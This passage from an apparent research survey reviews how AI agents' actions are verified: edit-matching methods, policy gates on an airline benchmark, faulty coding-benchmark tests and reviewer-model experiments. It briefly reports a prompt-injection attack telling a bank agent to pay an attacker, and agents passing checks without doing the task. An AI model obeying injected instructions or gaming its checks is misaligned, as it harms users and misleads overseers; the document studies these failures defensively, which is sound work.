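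For code edits, Althoubi used 640 changes to 224 Python files. He again fixed the correct result in advance, then altered the original file in ways that might happen between an agent reading it and editing it. Some alterations changed the indentation, and others added or removed lines above the target.

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly to an altered file | Silently misapplied |
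|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which also quotes neighbouring lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Most of the remaining cases were clean failures. When files shifted by a single line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of them. Replacing a whole function by name replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unaltered files, because some contained several functions with the same name.

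Quotation is safe only if the program rejects any quoted passage that occurs more than once. When Althoubi let the program use the first match instead, exact quotations caused silent errors in 2.0% of cases. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) found that search-and-replace failed in 11 of 97 edits, each time because the quoted passage was ambiguous. Unified diffs had no failures in that test, but they averaged 68 tokens per edit, compared with 48 for search-and-replace. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) also found quotation more accurate than line numbers, although its most compact quoting format still did much worse than rewriting all the code.

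Looser matching helps an edit succeed despite small changes in the file, but it also produces more wrong guesses. For edits with several separate parts, the closest-match method went wrong silently in 39% of cases, because each part came with less text to match. Some agents use very loose matching. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine methods in turn. One of them requires the first and last lines to match but, when several passages qualify, accepts a similarity of 0.3 for the lines between.

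Althoubi's own program, Robust-Apply, is much stricter:

1. It refuses a quotation that is too short to be reliable.
2. It applies the edit if the quotation matches exactly one passage, either exactly or after ignoring spacing.
3. Otherwise it scores the most similar passages. It uses the best one only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20.
4. In all other cases it refuses and tells the agent why.

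Robust-Apply silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of the single-part edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the closest-match method. Out of 1,000 such edits, closest match would get about 977 right and 23 silently wrong, while Robust-Apply would get about 510 right and refuse nearly all the others. Robust-Apply would therefore refuse roughly 20 more edits for each silent error it avoided.

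After a refusal, an agent can often reread the file and quote it again, which takes one more attempt. Althoubi did not run agents on whole tasks, so he didn't measure how often they recover. He considers the looser method reasonable where tests or a reviewer would catch a wrong edit afterwards.

### An airline's rules as gates

An agent can also make a well-formed request that its employer's rules forbid. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in their workshop paper *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, whether or not the policy allows it. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. In 78% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

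Reddy and colleagues placed four gates between the agent and the tools. Each is a small function that reads the database but can't change it:

- **Cancellation:** the fare, the time of booking, any insurance and any flights already taken must permit cancellation.
- **Baggage:** the number of free bags must fit the cabin and the customer's membership level.
- **Passengers:** the number of passengers on a booking must not change.
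- **Reading first:** the agent must have read a record before changing it.

If a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and can plan again.

With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts for 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

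Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero.

They also audited each gate by comparing its rejections with the correct solutions. The table includes a fifth gate, for the cheapest fares, which they left out of the final set.

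| Gate | Rejections | Wrong rejections | Change in success rate without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Reading first | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Cheapest fares | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

Forty of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were mistakes, so a team needs to audit gates written in ordinary code too.

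Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. The last column doesn't support this very well, since removing that gate lowered the result by only two points out of a gain of about twelve. They give no margins of error for these differences, so some may be noise. A task in which the customer states a false time to obtain a forbidden cancellation provides better support. Agents with the gate solved it all 16 times, while no version without the gate succeeded more than once in 16. The gate looked up the facts in the database, so the customer's false claim didn't affect its decision.

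Blocking a wrong action doesn't complete the task. In one case, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. An evaluation therefore needs to distinguish safety from success. *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, does this by counting safe and unsafe successes separately.

The gates also did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's shop, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in one gate blocked retries that the tool would have accepted. The size of the gain depended on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks selected for this type of error, it was 30 points instead of 12.

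Part of the gain may have come from the reasons the agent received, not only from the blocking. Stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt might also have produced part of the gain, but nobody tried this. Reddy and colleagues already had the test tasks when they wrote the gates, so success on new tasks might be lower.

### When a model writes the rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the policy into code and found that many of the resulting rules were unusable. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two look-ups that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. Another rule would have required the customer's approval just to check the status of a flight.

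Ordinary code can detect structural faults in rules by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the parameters they accept. This check found faults in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. After all the filters, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

A well-formed rule can still forbid legitimate work. To find such rules, Yu, Kim and Choi replay their rules over recorded runs of an agent without gates. A rule that would have refused many actions in successful runs is probably wrong. During development, they found one that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in such runs. Any team that keeps traces of successful runs could test a new gate this way before switching it on.

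| State-changing calls | Violations without gates | Violations with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The number of airline calls that obeyed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 without the gates to 113 with them, so the gates seem to have removed forbidden calls but few permitted ones.

The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy's clause on customer confirmation. Under a more permissive reading, the agent without gates broke the rules in 36.8% of its calls. To turn a vague clause into a gate, a programmer has to choose one meaning, which the gate then enforces on every customer.

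*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested 16 model-written rules on the same airline tasks. Without the rules, the open model Qwen3-235B made at least one change outside the correct solution in 54 of 100 runs. With them, no run made a change that the rules forbid. The two results measure different things, and the second was guaranteed because the same rules were used to block violations and to count them. The rules also permitted all 49 changes in the correct solutions, which is more informative.

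One refusal in the live runs shows that the order of actions matters. The agent tried to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The correct solution makes the same change, but only after upgrading the ticket to another cabin.

### Checks on answers and plans

The pilot by Afoud and Wu lets readers count directly what deterministic checks and a reviewing model each contributed. All versions of their agent used the same small model (8 billion parameters). Code ran up to seven checks on each answer, such as whether its type fitted the question. For example, a "who" question needs a person or an organisation as its answer.

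The deterministic checks produced eight of the pilot's nine corrections, without any extra model calls for checking. But they also rejected far more often, and for both kinds of checker, one rejection in three led to a correction.

In the ninth case, the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. All seven checks missed this, but the reviewing model flagged it. Afoud and Wu later found that three lines of code would have caught it. They recommend running a reviewing model during development and writing code checks for the errors it repeatedly catches.

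That works for crude mistakes, the main kind this small model made. In some informal runs with larger models, the agent settled on the wrong person or place and gave a fluent answer. The reviewing model rejected some of these answers, but the deterministic checks rejected none. The eight-to-one ratio is therefore unlikely to hold for stronger models.

Planning made the results worse. In some runs, the agent first divided the question into subtasks. Only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 without a plan. Afoud and Wu identify two causes:

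- **Too few steps:** the agent had 12 steps for four subtasks. Three steps are just enough to search, read and answer, so one failed search could ruin a subtask.
- **Spreading errors:** later subtasks built on the first wrong answer, as in the question about Sebastian Cabot.

A type check between the steps might have caught the Cabot error, because the third subtask was about the east coast of a region but the second had returned a person. Ordinary code could compare the two types. The pilot didn't include this check, so Afoud and Wu's explanation that planning failed for lack of one remains untested.

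These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because repeated runs without a plan gave identical results. The 12 successes appear to be the same four questions counted three times.

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the planning model also writes a checking function for every subtask. *Soteria* (2026) checks the whole plan before the agent acts, using the program verifier Dafny to try to prove that the plan can't get stuck and that none of its tool calls breaks the written policy. The proof relies on a description of what each tool requires and guarantees. If a tool reports a change it never made, as the airline system did in the experiments by He and colleagues, the description is false and the proof no longer offers protection.

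A plan for changing software can also be compared with the existing code. In *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), Taghavi and Bhavani check whether the files named in the plan exist and whether the required libraries are installed. Their system also searches the code for relevant information before each stage. They tested it on 32 tasks from five software projects.

The average quality score given by Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.51 to 3.57 out of 5 with the checks alone, and to 3.66 with both the searches and the checks. In a blind comparison of results from six of the tasks, people cast 19 votes for the version without the searches and checks, 8 for the version with them, and 33 for a tie. The evidence that the checks improved the code is therefore weak.

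### Code and models checking the same rules

Nguyen's *VerAct* compared the two kinds of checker on a much larger scale, with four language models and 28,080 episodes. The agents had to respect safety limits, such as a maximum medicine dose or a financial threshold. In VerAct, a language model proposes each action, and a symbolic checker, which applies formal rules, decides whether it is safe.

This arrangement reached a success rate of 80.1% without breaking any limits. Guardrails based on model-generated code reached 15.4%. When language models had to verify their own actions, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes this mostly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%).

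Code is good at adding up doses and comparing dates, and formal rules could express the limits in this experiment exactly. The comparison is therefore good evidence against asking a model to do either task. It is weak evidence about questions such as whether a paragraph supports a claim, for which formal rules are hard to write. Generated code scored low, though Yu, Kim and Choi did get useful gates from model-written rules, but only after discarding most of them.

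### When the reference is wrong

In the experiments so far, the reference was mostly right but the check was incomplete. Programming benchmarks provide evidence of what happens when the reference is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and changes the code. The change, called a patch, counts as correct if it passes tests the agent can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out.

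OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%)** require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A correct patch that uses another name fails.
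- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%)** require more than the description asks for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.
- **Other faults** affect the remaining 5.1%.

The 138 audited problems were not a random sample, because a faulty test makes a problem hard to solve. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the unexamined problems may include more.

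OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter selected 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. Human reviewers judged 249 of them broken, and AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its own models compete on these benchmarks, so it benefits if unsolved tasks turn out to be unfair, but its published examples are easy to verify.

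Other tests are too weak. In the human review of SWE-bench Pro, the most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks was low test coverage, which could let an incomplete solution pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by adding stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones.

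In one example, the program must convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a numeric password and rejects them. But Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise the task as reorganising the code, with no mention of numeric passwords, so the new test is arguably too broad.

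*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that all 500 problems were inspected before the main evaluation, and that 53 of them had added tests tied to one particular solution. These tests were corrected or removed. Earlier estimates of wrong patches that pass are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8% of passing patches to be wrong, and another in which 12.75% of all the patches examined were wrong but passed. These studies covered other agents and used other methods, so the 19.8% is not necessarily too high, though it does depend on the new tests being right.

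A test that is too narrow can lead an agent to break correct code. Anyone who makes tests stricter therefore also needs to measure how many correct solutions the tests reject.

### Valid actions that nobody wanted

A check against a correct reference can still pass an action that the user didn't want. Althoubi's checks establish that a command or edit can run as written, but he states that they don't judge whether it is the right thing to do. A command to delete an existing file is valid even if the user wanted to keep that file. In the airline setting, a gate will let an agent cancel the wrong reservation as long as that reservation is eligible for cancellation.

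Yu, Kim and Choi encountered this limit when they tested their gates against prompt injection, an attack in which text the agent reads contains hostile instructions. In a simulated bank, the instructions were to send money to an attacker. One of their rules allowed payments only to people the customer had named or previously paid. Across 288 attacks, no money reached the attacker's account, but in eight the agent sent the payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rule permitted.

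The same rule blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in a bill. When not under attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gates and 79.2% without them, although with 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

A validator can check an agent's work against the user's intent only if it has a reference that expresses that intent. Batole, Khomh and Rajan point out in *RefineAct* that conventional software often has a specification, while an agent receives only a request in ordinary language. Their system derives a specification from the request and checks the agent's actions against it before they run. Gurram's validator also took its requirements from the user's request.

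This works well for details that the request states, such as a city or a date. If the request is ambiguous, whoever writes the specification has to guess, and a model may make the same wrong guess as the agent. For actions that can't be undone, the pipeline can instead show the user exactly what will happen and ask for confirmation.

An agent that can see what a check examines may also pass it without doing the task, like the solver in Aksu's model that searches for wrong answers the check will accept. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

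Hiding a check from the model helps only if the model can't learn what the check requires from another source. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's published release notes. That knowledge let it pass, but an agent working on a company's private code could not have it.

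## Experiments with adversarial and independent reviewers

Code can compare a figure with a table cell, but pipelines usually use a reviewing model for questions code can't answer, such as whether a tutorial will mislead its readers or whether a mathematical proof has a gap. A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the author adds little, so designers hide some information from the reviewer, choose a different model, or change what it looks for.

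### What each design hides from the reviewer

In self-review, a model checks its work in the same conversation that produced it, so it has access to the request, the finished work and all the reasoning behind it, including any mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) raises the concern that a model in this position tends to defend what it has already said.

In a fresh-session review, the pipeline opens a new session with the same model and passes it the finished work without the reasoning that produced it. The original request may be included or left out. Without the request, the reviewer has to evaluate the work on its merits instead of checking it against requirements, but it may miss omissions because it has no record of what the user asked for.

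A different model can review the work with the same information withheld, and its judgment also comes from different training. However, models from different developers may still share training data or make the same mistakes.

OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), divides the review of a mathematical proof between two agents:

1. The proposer splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists anything that might be wrong. Its aim is to miss no serious error, so it can afford to suspect too much.
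2. The validator receives the problem, the whole proof and a single suspected error. It decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms at least one such error.

The validator needs to weigh only one suspicion from the list. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares this to a human referee, who first suspects a step and then works out whether the suspicion is justified. Liu also cites a finding that models that fail to locate a mistake can often correct it once told where it is.

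*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer called an isolated challenger for planning problems. In one example, an agent had to schedule 36 operations in several rooms that share one robotic device. The agent wrote both the program that produced the schedule and the checks for it. Both omitted the rule that two rooms can't use the device at once, so an impossible schedule passed. The challenger works in a new context and can't change any files. It receives the task, the data, the schedule and the results of the code checks, then looks for a counterexample, meaning specific entries in the schedule that break a specific rule.

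The challenger has all the evidence but can't see how the agent arrived at its plan, which seems right. Step 4 in the revenue example was also a separate reviewer, but it lacked the annual report, so using a different model there would not have helped much. Showing a reviewer earlier verdicts may be harmful. Song recalls an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director could see one another's conclusions, and the later stages only confirmed them. This account comes from a preprint that has not passed peer review.

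### Thirty documents with 150 planted errors

Song compared several of these designs on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to the run logs, the same model then planted five errors in each of the 30 pieces, such as false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song ran each of ten review conditions three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

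The table shows six of the ten. The three models from other developers received only the finished work, as Claude did in a fresh session. The F1 score combines the two columns before it.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
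| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored highest, whether or not it saw the request. Its lead in F1 over the fresh session could be due to chance, but the two may still differ in quality. GPT-5.4 found a noticeably larger share of the errors, but more of its findings matched no error, which partly offset that advantage in F1. Based on these results, a team that considers missed errors much worse than false alarms might prefer GPT-5.4.

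The F1 scores for self-review and review in a fresh session differed by only 1.5 points, which offers little evidence that a clean context is enough to improve review. The fresh session also lacked the request, so even this small difference could be due to either the clean context or the missing request.

### One reviewer from each model, or two from the same

Suppose a team can afford two reviews. Song counted how many planted errors at least one of the two found.

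| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude in a fresh session, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| The mixed pair, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The last two rows leave out one piece because a session on it failed. The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by 14 points, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 22 points. It beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4 points, which could be chance.

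This makes it hard to attribute the gain to using *different* models. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the run behind the table, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Separating the two explanations would require reviewers of equal ability, or swapping the roles so that Claude reviews work by GPT-5.4. Song had one author model and only one reviewing model at each level of ability, and says the experiment can't separate the explanations.

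Still, the two models found partly different errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their successes had been independent. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

The headline result also depends on the choice of run. It uses the best of Claude's three fresh-session runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. These ranges don't overlap, so mixed pairs still did better, but the combinations reuse the same runs and aren't separate replications.

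The type of work may affect which reviewer is better. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 (40.7%), compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, all six conditions with another developer's model scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while the four Claude conditions scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but the pattern on tutorials is consistent enough to justify a follow-up.

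### Records that did not survive an audit

Before the analysis, Song checked all 900 records and excluded two groups. The first was a complete run of self-review in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so they may not have come from a reviewing model. The second was 14 sessions with other models that had crashed or returned unreadable output. These had originally counted as reviews that found nothing.

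With the suspect run included, self-review had an F1 of 24.5%, and a simple test suggested that a fresh session was better. The first exclusion removes that run, which raises self-review's F1 to 27.1% and leaves no evidence of a difference. The remaining Claude records also lack the model's raw output, so Song treats them as unverified.

A program scored the findings, and it could count one as correct for naming the right line even if it described a different problem. The program also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the run used for the headline result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most other reviews were in Korean. The program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings as a result, which would exaggerate the benefit of the mixed pair.

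Song also tried the comparison on public data from *ReaLMistake*, a benchmark of errors in models' responses. Two reviews by different models found 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by one model, which is not a detectable difference. The models were from early 2024 and judged whole responses, so this neither confirms nor refutes the main result. In a small trial on 12 news articles, the two models together found more errors than either alone, but the combined total came from six reviews and each model's own total from three.

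### A challenger that seemed to make all the difference

Ma and colleagues report a far larger effect for their isolated challenger. They tested VERAS on six hard planning tasks, removing one component at a time. The full system solved five tasks, but it solved none without the challenger and three without the code checks.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The results for the full system came from the original evaluation, whereas the versions with parts removed ran later. The full system solved only 12 of 34 hard tasks in that evaluation, so it had done unusually well on the six tasks. A second run of the unchanged system might also have solved fewer than five. Ma and colleagues consider the comparison too small to estimate what each component contributes.

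On the full benchmark, VERAS solved 46 of 107 tasks, compared with a published result of 38 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the same model, GPT-5.4. VERAS differs from Codex in several ways besides the challenger, and its developers had examined failures on these tasks while building it. The surgery example is a good reason to have someone reread the task without the author's assumptions. It is still unclear how often a challenger running on the same model notices what the author forgot, since a fresh context does not remove biases that come from training.

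### Why models accept their own mistakes

A model might overlook its own mistake because it doesn't check what it has written or because it can't recognize the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places: the user's message, and the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued.

Tsui measured the loss as

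$$1-\frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer, even though it is able to correct the other 52. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show an answer being corrected partway through.

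These were planted errors. When Tsui presented mistakes the models had made on their own in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a mistake out of the model's own answer therefore helps with errors the model can recognise, but the models still missed most of their natural errors. This may help explain why a fresh session did so little in Song's experiment. In addition, Song's self-reviewing model was explicitly asked to check a finished answer, not to continue an unfinished one.

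*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models for self-preference on questions about medical images. Each model first answered the questions, then judged in a fresh context whether an answer was correct, without being told who had written it. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

That could mean they accept almost anything. So Jin and colleagues collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them, without saying which model each answer came from. They adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how believable their errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

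When a model answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases, apparently because it misread the image both times, not because it was biased toward the earlier answer. Hiding the proposed answer from a reviewer, a common remedy for bias, does not prevent such repeated misreadings.

Wrong approvals also tended to persist. When the model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved at the end. At most 5.9% were corrected. Jin and colleagues tested small models on a task that demands fine visual distinctions and found fewer false approvals on general images, so the rates don't transfer directly to a large model checking text.

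### Do different models share their mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

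Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the author and reviewer models could therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike. Some of this agreement might come from faulty answer keys, since two accurate models would choose the same correct option and both be marked wrong.

A reviewer that reaches the same wrong answer as the model it checks will approve that answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

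Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, appear to have found the opposite. Their LLM judges decided whether a research report, or the work recorded in a coding agent's trace, met a single requirement. People had established the correct verdicts for 2,458 such cases. Among three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on coding.

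The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Peng and colleagues measure how often two judges make mistakes on the same cases. Peng's judges could only answer yes or no, so two judges that are both wrong always give the same verdict, and Kim's measure would be 100% for any pair of them.

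An overlap also means little without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. Two judges that are rarely wrong will rarely be wrong together, even if their mistakes are related. The table gives a rough comparison, with the chance levels for the last three rows calculated here from published figures.

| Comparison | Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong option, when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
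| Kim and colleagues, second leaderboard | Same wrong option, when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Song, Claude and GPT-5.4 | Errors both missed, out of those either missed | 57% | 43% |
| Peng and colleagues, reports | Cases both misjudged, out of those either misjudged | 16% | about 4% |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | Cases both misjudged, out of those either misjudged | 21% | about 7% |

The last two rows assume that "overlap" has its usual meaning, and they estimate each judge's error rate from a score that weights met and unmet requirements equally. The exact numbers could therefore differ somewhat, but the gap is large. By this estimate, the 16.1% overlap is about four times what independent judges would produce, even though it looks like independence. If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors overlap by 16.1%, both are wrong about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.64%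 for independent judges.

This is still useful diversity, and the kind of task may partly explain it. A multiple-choice question has only a few plausible wrong answers, so models that lack the same piece of knowledge may choose the same one. Checking a requirement means searching a long text, on average 7,100 tokens for a report and 49,400 for a coding trace, and each model may overlook a different passage. Differences in strictness also contribute. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated an optional condition as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. These two kinds of error can't occur on the same case, since the first rejects good work and the second accepts bad work.

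Strict and lenient judges complement each other only if somebody resolves their disagreements. Rejecting whenever either judge objects would keep the strict judge's false alarms and add the few correct objections that only the lenient judge raises.

### Faults that are not there

Reviewers produce many complaints even without hostile instructions. Song asked in neutral terms for any errors, and the models from other developers still returned nearly four findings per review that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real defects that Claude introduced while writing, since Song counted only planted errors as correct.

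Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the unmatched findings reflected the reviewer's training instead of the work under review, and most of these claimed that an existing tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer whose knowledge is older than the author's will regularly make this mistake. Severity labels were a poor filter, because reviewers marked 54.7% of unmatched findings as major or critical, compared with 70.0% of correct ones.

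Pressure to find more can make this worse. In the second pass, Song told Claude that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it had not criticised before. The share of findings that matched a planted error fell from 26.2% to 21.0%. The share of planted errors that Claude found also fell, perhaps partly because the prompt steered it away from those it had already found.

None of these experiments changes only the instruction to refute, though Peng and colleagues come closest. On a fifth of their cases, they told six judges to accept a requirement only if the work met it explicitly and completely, and to reject anything ambiguous. The table shows how many points the score changed compared with the normal instructions, where the score is the average of accuracy on met and unmet requirements.

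| Judge | Strict instructions, reports | Strict instructions, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 |

The strict instruction helped the two weakest judges on coding and harmed the strongest, perhaps because the weak judges had been approving too much while the strong one was already strict enough. The combined score doesn't show how many false alarms the instruction caused. The coding part of the test had only about 30 unmet requirements, so changing the verdict on one moves the score by roughly two points, and small differences mean little. The instruction, "accept only what is explicit", is also milder than an adversarial one such as "find a reason to reject this".

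A reviewer that demands complete justification can reject sound work. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent checked every step of 21 proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. It rejected all the invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. The underlying model didn't know certain conventions of the field, under which some mathematical objects are assumed to have a property even when no one states it. Experts fill such gaps automatically, but a reviewer that needs every step justified reports them as errors.

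### Making the reviewer prove its objection

One remedy is to let the reviewer suspect freely but make a second agent confirm each suspicion. This is OSVerify's design, and a short calculation shows how reliable the second agent has to be. If the proposer raises $m$ false suspicions about a correct proof, and the validator wrongly confirms each with probability $q$, independently of the others, the system rejects the proof with probability

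$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If each correct proof draws ten false suspicions and the validator is wrong 5% of the time, the system would reject 40% of correct proofs. Keeping that share below 5% requires a validator that is wrong only about once in 200 times. One way to reach that error rate is to ask the validator several times and count votes. Liu reports that stricter limits on false alarms require more votes.

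Judging a single suspected error seems to be easier than judging a whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measured how well the open model gpt-oss-120b ranks good items above bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single suspected errors. The two tests contain different items, though, and some false suspicions may be very easy to dismiss.

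The results for the complete system are more informative. Liu, who refers to OSVerify as one of "our" systems, reports the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it is too weak to be reliable on these problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
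| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judges | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the judge could meet the limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same number of tokens, so its lead doesn't come only from using more compute. The 5% limit is imprecise because FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions. The limit allows one wrong rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

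The validator can also filter another system's objections. On Hard2Verify, it raised the share of invalid solutions rejected by a multi-agent debate from 71.2% to 80.8%, with no wrong rejections. This is perhaps the most practical result for a team whose current reviewer raises too many objections, since the team could keep that reviewer.

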